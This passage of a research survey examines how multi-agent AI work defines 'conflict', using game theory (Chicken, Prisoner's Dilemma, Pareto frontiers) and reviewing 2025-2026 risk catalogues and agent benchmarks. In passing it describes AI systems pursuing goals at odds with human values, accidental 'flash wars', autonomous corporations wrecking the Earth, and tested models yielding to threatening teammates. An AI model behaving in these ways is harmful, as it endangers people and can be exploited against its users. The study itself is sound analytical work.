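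Clifton and colleagues assumed that the expected losses from such conflicts are high enough to be worth thinking about, and wrote that they would not argue for this. Expected loss is the probability of a conflict multiplied by the damage it does, and the probability can fall as the damage rises. Suppose each driver in a game of Chicken loses C in a crash (C was 10 in Clifton's version). In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each dares with probability 1/C. They crash with probability 1/C², so each driver's expected loss from crashes is C × 1/C² = 1/C, which gets smaller as the crash gets worse.

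This changes if crashes can also happen by accident. The last column of the table adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that the cars collide whatever the drivers choose.

| Loss from a crash | Chance that both drivers dare | Expected loss | Expected loss with accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 1 |

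With accidents included, the expected loss first falls and then rises, and for the worst crashes almost all of it comes from accidents. Real AI systems may not behave like these drivers, but the table suggests that the assumption of high expected losses is more reliable for conflicts that can start by mistake, such as a flash war, than for those that start only when someone decides the risk is worth taking.

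Clifton and colleagues expected their main disagreements with people who doubted the value of their research to be about how likely and how large various conflicts would be, rather than whether such conflicts are possible. They regarded their series as a first step and compared it to early work on AI alignment, which had to show that misaligned AI was possible before researchers could discuss how probable it was.

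They also wanted to prevent conflicts that could lead to outcomes worse than extinction. ARCHES has no category for such outcomes because it distinguishes only between survival and extinction.

### Inefficiency without disaster

Clifton conceded that the 2022 definition of costly conflict doesn't separate especially bad conflicts from outcomes like those of Yudkowsky's bargaining method, in which agents waste something but avoid catastrophe. In the earlier illustration, A wanted 60 of the territory and B wanted 50, and they left 10 unused.

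The waste discourages greed, because A gets the share that B considers fair for A, whatever A claims. If A announced that 80 was its fair share, it would still get 50, while B's share would fall to 20 and the waste would rise to 30. In general, if A thinks its fair share is x and B thinks its fair share is y, the waste is x + y − 100. Two agents with similar ideas of fairness therefore lose very little.

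Suppose instead that A had committed to fight for 60 and B for 50. War would waste 20 if each side lost 10, and 90 if their weapons made each side lose 45. The bargaining method would still waste only 10. All three results count as costly conflict under the 2022 definition, because both sides would have preferred another outcome each time.

This matters less for Clifton's list of causes than for the priorities one might draw from it. The list is meant to explain why rational agents end up with less than they could have had, and it can do that for both small and large losses, but it can't show which cause produces the worst conflicts. A researcher who counted conflicts without considering how much was lost in each might conclude that a careful bargaining method had achieved nothing, when it had replaced a ruinous war with a dispute that left some land unused.

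### Low stakes and high stakes in 2025

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* deliberately moves away from catastrophic scenarios. Hammond and colleagues found those of Critch and others illuminating, but wanted to offer "more concrete examples at a more modest scale", and based their own on real events and experiments where they could. In one example, which they acknowledged is very low-stakes, AI assistants reserve a table at every restaurant in town. This still counts as conflict by the same rule as a war, because the diners could all have done better.

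Researchers can run small cases many times and vary the conditions, which they can't do with wars between AGIs. It is unclear whether remedies that work on restaurant bookings also work when a mistake can't be corrected afterwards. Hammond and colleagues wrote that better tests are needed to find out how severe the risks are, including checks of how well simulations match real deployments.

In discussing governance, they distinguished higher-stakes cases, such as US legislation to require human oversight of nuclear strategy, from lower-stakes ones, such as rules that protect individual users. They gave no criterion for the distinction. These examples are easy to tell apart without one, but a bank run caused by assistants that move their users' money would be harder to classify.

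### Why payoffs can't supply a threshold

Adding a minimum shortfall from the frontier would not repair the definition. Multiplying one player's payoffs, as in the earlier example of exploitation, changes the apparent size of the loss but not that player's preferences or the frontier. In Clifton's Prisoner's Dilemma, the players seem to lose 2 points in total when both defect. If all of B's payoffs are 100 times larger, they seem to lose 101. A threshold of 50 points would make only the second version catastrophic, although both describe the same situation.

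If u is a player's payoff, then a × u + b, with a above zero, represents the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Because a is arbitrary, so is the size of the gap between two payoffs.

A loss measured as a fraction of a player's own payoff range stays the same when the payoffs are rescaled. B's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma range from −3 to 0, and B loses one third of that range through mutual defection. The fraction is the same on the other scale. One could therefore call a conflict catastrophic if someone loses, say, 90% of their range, but the range depends on what the game includes. In a game that is only about dinner, the worst outcome is no dinner, so a diner who can't find a table loses 100%. The measure would distinguish a missed dinner from a war only if every game included everything that could happen to the player, including death.

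The actual harm from a conflict can also increase without changing which outcomes are Pareto-efficient. If the loss from a crash in Chicken rises from 10 to 10,000, the crash is still off the Pareto frontier and the other three outcomes are still on it.

### Measures from outside the game

A threshold therefore has to come from something other than the parties' payoffs, such as deaths, lost resources or irreversibility. Human survival and suffering, both described above, are measures of this kind. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Written evidence (RSK0063)* to the UK Parliament uses a third, whether the world could recover. It distinguishes global catastrophic risks, which leave room for a meaningful recovery, from existential risks, which don't. Its existential risks include the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so they cover some of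 the bleak futures that Critch and Krueger left out.

The measures disagree with one another and with the definition of conflict, as five imagined cases show.

| Case | Conflict by the 2025 definition? | Ends human survival? | Rules out recovery? | S-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants reserve every table in town | Yes | No | No | No |
| A war that both sides would rather have settled kills a billion people, and the survivors rebuild | Yes | No | No | Probably not, if expected future suffering is far larger |
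| Autonomous corporations make the Earth uninhabitable without fighting | No, if sparing people would have cost them something | Yes | Yes | Only if it also causes suffering on a vast scale |
| After humanity has died out, two AI systems that feel nothing wreck a galaxy in a war that both would rather have avoided | Yes | Already ended | Already ruled out | No |
| The winner of a war keeps everyone else in permanent misery because it wants them to suffer | No | No | Yes | Yes, if enough beings suffer |

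The war that kills a billion people is the most awkward entry, because almost anyone would call it a catastrophe, yet it meets none of the three stricter tests. A threshold based on deaths would include it but exclude the misery in the last row.

A definition based on deaths also has to specify what a war's death toll is compared with. Suppose a war kills a million people, and the only settlement both governments would have accepted required an evacuation in which 300,000 would have died. The parties could then have avoided 700,000 deaths. If the threshold is 800,000, the war is catastrophic when all deaths are counted, but not when only avoidable deaths are. If there were several possible settlements with different death tolls, the number of avoidable deaths depends on which one the war is compared with, and the Pareto frontier doesn't determine which one to use.

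Historians have counted the dead in many wars, so a threshold in deaths also allows at least a rough estimate of how often conflicts between states have crossed it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk noted that existential catastrophes are unprecedented by definition, since no one could have recovered from an earlier one. Estimates of how often AI conflict would end in such a catastrophe therefore have to rest on arguments about mechanisms, such as the speed of escalation and the number of ways a war can start by accident.

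## How papers and benchmarks since 2025 use the word conflict

Researchers have adopted the 2025 report's three categories more widely than its definitions. They now often name miscoordination, conflict and collusion together, and several cite the report when they do, but they tend to describe conflict without mentioning the Pareto frontier. People who build tests for AI agents use "conflict" for quite different things, such as two agents giving contradictory accounts of the same facts.

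### Catalogues of risks and tests

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, partly because researchers kept using one name for different risks and different names for the same risk. One of its 24 subdomains is multi-agent risks, which it traces either to incentives, "which can lead to conflict or collusion", or to the structure of a group of agents, which can produce cascading failures, selection pressures, security holes and a lack of shared information and trust. Most of this list matches the 2025 report's risk factors, but the list leaves out miscoordination and does not define conflict.

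The word appears again in the same table, in a subdomain on AI systems that pursue their own goals "in conflict with human goals or values". Conflict here means misalignment, so a system can be in conflict with its designers before it has done anything. The 2025 report deliberately left misalignment out.

Some Pareto-inefficient outcomes, however, belong to other subdomains. If AI developers all rush out unsafe systems when each would have preferred that they all go slower, the outcome is Pareto-inefficient, but Slattery and colleagues would classify it under "competitive dynamics", among the socioeconomic harms.

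They also label each risk as intentional, if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, or unintentional. Rational gambles don't fit either label well. In the earlier territory example, A demanded 90 knowing that this would lead to war 30% of the time, but hoped to avoid war.

Only 7% of the frameworks covered multi-agent risks. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that dealt with a single category of risk, so this figure measures how often general lists of AI risks include multi-agent risks and is weak evidence of how much specialised work exists.

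Tests are more common than one might infer from the 7%. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 safety tests published between April 2023 and March 2026, and found that interaction between agents was the main source of pressure in nine of them. It rated the coverage of multi-agent risks as high. Its description of that category cites the 2025 report and lists collusion, cascading failures, information leaks, emergent harmful behaviour and coordination failures, but not conflict. It mentions agents that "work at cross-purposes", which could include rivals, but attributes the resulting harm to miscoordination.

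Li and colleagues warned that coverage counts often overstate how deeply the tests examine a risk. Of the 40 tests, 24 measured only unsafe behaviour and not how useful the agent was. Conflict in the 2025 sense would be especially hard to find with the usual methods because, as with the war games described earlier, a count of forbidden actions can't show whether an outcome is off the frontier, and a measure of whether one agent finished its task covers only one party.

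### Licences that nobody sells

Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, imagine a market in which authors' AI agents negotiate with other agents over the use of copyrighted works. They draw on the 2025 report for how such a market could fail, but define conflict as what arises when agents with divergent interests are "unable to reach mutually acceptable outcomes".

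If granting a licence costs an author 3 in lost sales and the licence is worth 8 to an AI company, any price between 3 and 8 would leave both better off, so a failure to agree is conflict by either definition. If the licence is worth only 2 to the company, a sale at any price would leave at least one of them worse off, but the copyright definition, read literally, still counts a failure to agree as conflict. The two agents might also accept a licence for a single article when both would have preferred a deal for the author's whole archive. That outcome is off the frontier, but the copyright definition does not count it as conflict because it is mutually acceptable.

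Jurcys and Fenwick classify most missed bargains as miscoordination, which they describe as individually rational agents reaching a collectively suboptimal result when a win-win was available. They mention the Prisoner's Dilemma as a classic model. In one of their examples, an author's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, but the buyer's agent walks away after two. If the asking price is 10 and the discounted price is 5, the company in the example above would have gained 3 and the author 2 from a discounted sale, but both get nothing. Under the 2025 scheme this is conflict, because the author wants a high price and the company a low one.

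They justify their label by assuming that all the agents share a broad goal, such as selling as many licences as possible. But if that were the agents' only goal, the author's agent would have no reason to hold back its discount.

The choice of label affects which remedy looks sufficient. A common protocol could keep two agents from walking away one refusal too early, but it would not keep a buyer who is willing to pay 10 from refusing three times to get the discount. Jurcys and Fenwick propose safeguards that would help with such refusals, including disclosure rules, negotiation logs that others can audit, and access to benchmark licensing terms. These address private information, which agents with a single shared goal would have little reason to hide.

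### Is conflict a failure at all?

*Institutional AI* uses "miscoordination" in two senses. In its list of risks that affect a whole system, the word means "locally rational policies generating globally harmful outcomes", which describes the Prisoner's Dilemma well. That list reserves "conflict escalation" for hostile exchanges that feedback loops amplify. Later, the paper adopts the 2025 report's three categories and treats miscoordination as a "proper failure", in which agents don't reach their objectives and better protocols and error handling can fix the problem.

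On this second account, conflict and collusion are direct consequences of agents maximising utility rather than failures in the traditional sense, because such agents will take an action that serves them well even if their training discouraged it.

This is right for collusion, since firms that fix prices get what they want, but not for conflict. When both players defect in Clifton's Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets −2 although both could have had −1, so they have also failed to reach their objectives. The argument is right that better reasoning alone won't prevent such outcomes, as Hammond and colleagues had already pointed out. They still called conflict a failure, since people would have wanted the agents to cooperate.

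The argument also covers too little of what the 2025 definition counts as conflict. It leaves out agents that maximise poorly, such as the GovSim agents that emptied their lake in the first month, and agents that predict each other wrongly, such as two drivers who crash because each expected the other to swerve.

*Institutional AI* proposes changing the incentives by subtracting a penalty S from the payoff of any agent that departs from the social optimum, the outcome with the highest total payoff. The social optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium if S is larger than the most any agent could gain by departing from it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1, so a penalty of 1.5 is enough. Defecting then yields −1.5 instead of 0 against a cooperator, which is worse than the −1 from cooperating, and −3.5 against a defector, which is worse than the −3 from cooperating.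 Both players therefore cooperate whatever they expect of each other.

In Stag Hunt, the condition requires no penalty because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, yet both hunters can still take hares. A penalty of 1.5 for taking a hare would prevent this, because a hare would then be worth at most −0.5 when the other hunter also takes one, less than the 0 from hunting the stag alone. Like DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem on conditional disclosure, the condition guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the agents will reach it.

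Penalties also require someone who can detect a violation, judge the evidence and enforce the result. In the paper's simplest version, an agent is either active or suspended, and one violation brings a suspension of fixed length. An aggressive agent might accept the suspension and break the rules anyway. More elaborate versions add warnings and fines. This approach suits a marketplace with one operator much better than it suits rival governments' systems, since the lack of an enforcer is a large part of why Fearon's states could not trust each other's promises.

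### Contradictory reports and forgotten locks

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong et al., 2026) tests 15 models on 600 tasks in which an agent uses a computer alongside other agents. "Conflict" means that the other agents' reports are out of date or contradict one another, or that the agents compete for permissions and files. For example, an agent relying on old data reports that a software update has succeeded and urges sending users' traffic to the new version, while live dashboards show that the update is failing. The tested agent has to notice this and undo the update. The other agents exist only in logs and messages, so the tested agent never talks to them live.

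GPT-6 Astra did best and completed 28.7% of the tasks, although it passed about two-thirds of the individual checks. To separate finding a problem from fixing it, Lai and colleagues compared tasks that required only an investigation with tasks in which the agent also had to act, for instance by revoking a permission. Across 12 scenarios, the pass rate was 28.1% for investigating and 11.0% for acting. In eight control scenarios, the pass rate hardly differed between the matching tasks. Having to act lowered the pass rate by an estimated 18.2 percentage points. This estimate is rough because there were so few scenarios. Its 95% interval runs from 7.2 to 29.1, and an exact test just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.052).

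Contradictory reports are disagreements about facts, not interests. Everyone involved, including the agent with the old data, would presumably have preferred a working update. Under the 2025 scheme, a bad result would be miscoordination at most. It might not count as a multi-agent failure, since a single agent could make the same mistake by trusting an old log file.

An agent that finishes its work but forgets to release its lock on a shared file blocks the other agents and gains nothing. Releasing the file would help them without hurting the agent, so the outcome is Pareto-inefficient, though it is not costly conflict in the 2022 sense. Every model failed at least 58% of the closing steps, which include releasing locks and handing over tasks. But Lai and colleagues scored only what the tested agent did, so the results measure how often agents fail at these steps, not how much the other agents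 lose.

The results are probably better evidence about miscoordination, which Hammond and colleagues expected to fade as AI improves. Newer models did better, with GPT-6 Astra completing more than twice as many tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less. Claude Opus 5 rose from 23.5% at low effort to 25.2% at high effort, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it ran out of steps.

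### Giving way to a pushy colleague

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, took their sense of conflict from research on human teams, where it means a disagreement that the team can resolve well or badly. They tested 18 models on 240 teamwork tasks, 30 of them on handling conflict. In these 30, the model divides resources with a teammate that follows a branching script, pressing for its own split, trying to make the model feel guilty and threatening to leave. The model succeeds if the two agree on the split with the highest combined value.

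The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the best split every time when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs. They found it in 84% of runs with a reasonable teammate and in 14% with a pushy one. They almost always asked the pushy teammate what it needed and then accepted its split in 81% of runs. In one camping-supplies task, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best split, worth 39 points, but agreed to one worth 37 when the other side threatened to walk away.

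An outcome can have a lower total score and still be Pareto-efficient. Suppose, with made-up values, that there are three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each food package is worth 5 points to the model's side and 3 to the teammate's, each water package 4 and 5, and each firewood package 3 and 4.

| Split | Model's side | Teammate's side | Total | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
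| Model's side takes all the food, teammate's side the rest | 15 | 27 | 42 | Yes |
| Teammate's side also takes one package of food | 10 | 30 | 40 | Yes |
| Model's side takes two food and one water, teammate's side the rest | 14 | 25 | 39 | No |

The second and third splits both fail the benchmark's test, but only the third is conflict by the 2025 definition, because both sides would gain by swapping a package of water for one of food. The second split favors the teammate, but no trade would make both sides better off. A teammate who pushes for its own advantage seems more likely to produce a split like the second than one like the third, so many of the failures may be efficient.

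Thirteen of the tasks are based on recorded human negotiations. Only one of the 13 human pairs reached the highest possible combined score, compared with 24% of the flagship models' runs on those tasks. But each person was bargaining for their own points, and a pair could have reached the Pareto frontier without reaching the highest combined score.

The scoring of the runs is even further from Fearon's concerns. A model gets full marks for the best split, half marks for holding firm without reaching it, and nothing for giving in. Wu and colleagues reasoned that holding firm protects the team from a worse deal. But if it ends in no deal, both sides may lose more than they would have by accepting the weaker split. On average, the splits that the flagship models reached under pressure were still worth 95% of the best total.

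Handling conflict was also the only one of the eight skills at which models did worse if they were better at the others. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to the pushy teammate in 90% of runs at its default setting and in 96% when it reasoned for longer. A model like this would seldom end up in a ruinous standoff, but anyone who learned that it usually gives in could profit from threatening it. The benchmark can't test what two stubborn systems would do to each other, because one side in every negotiation follows a script.
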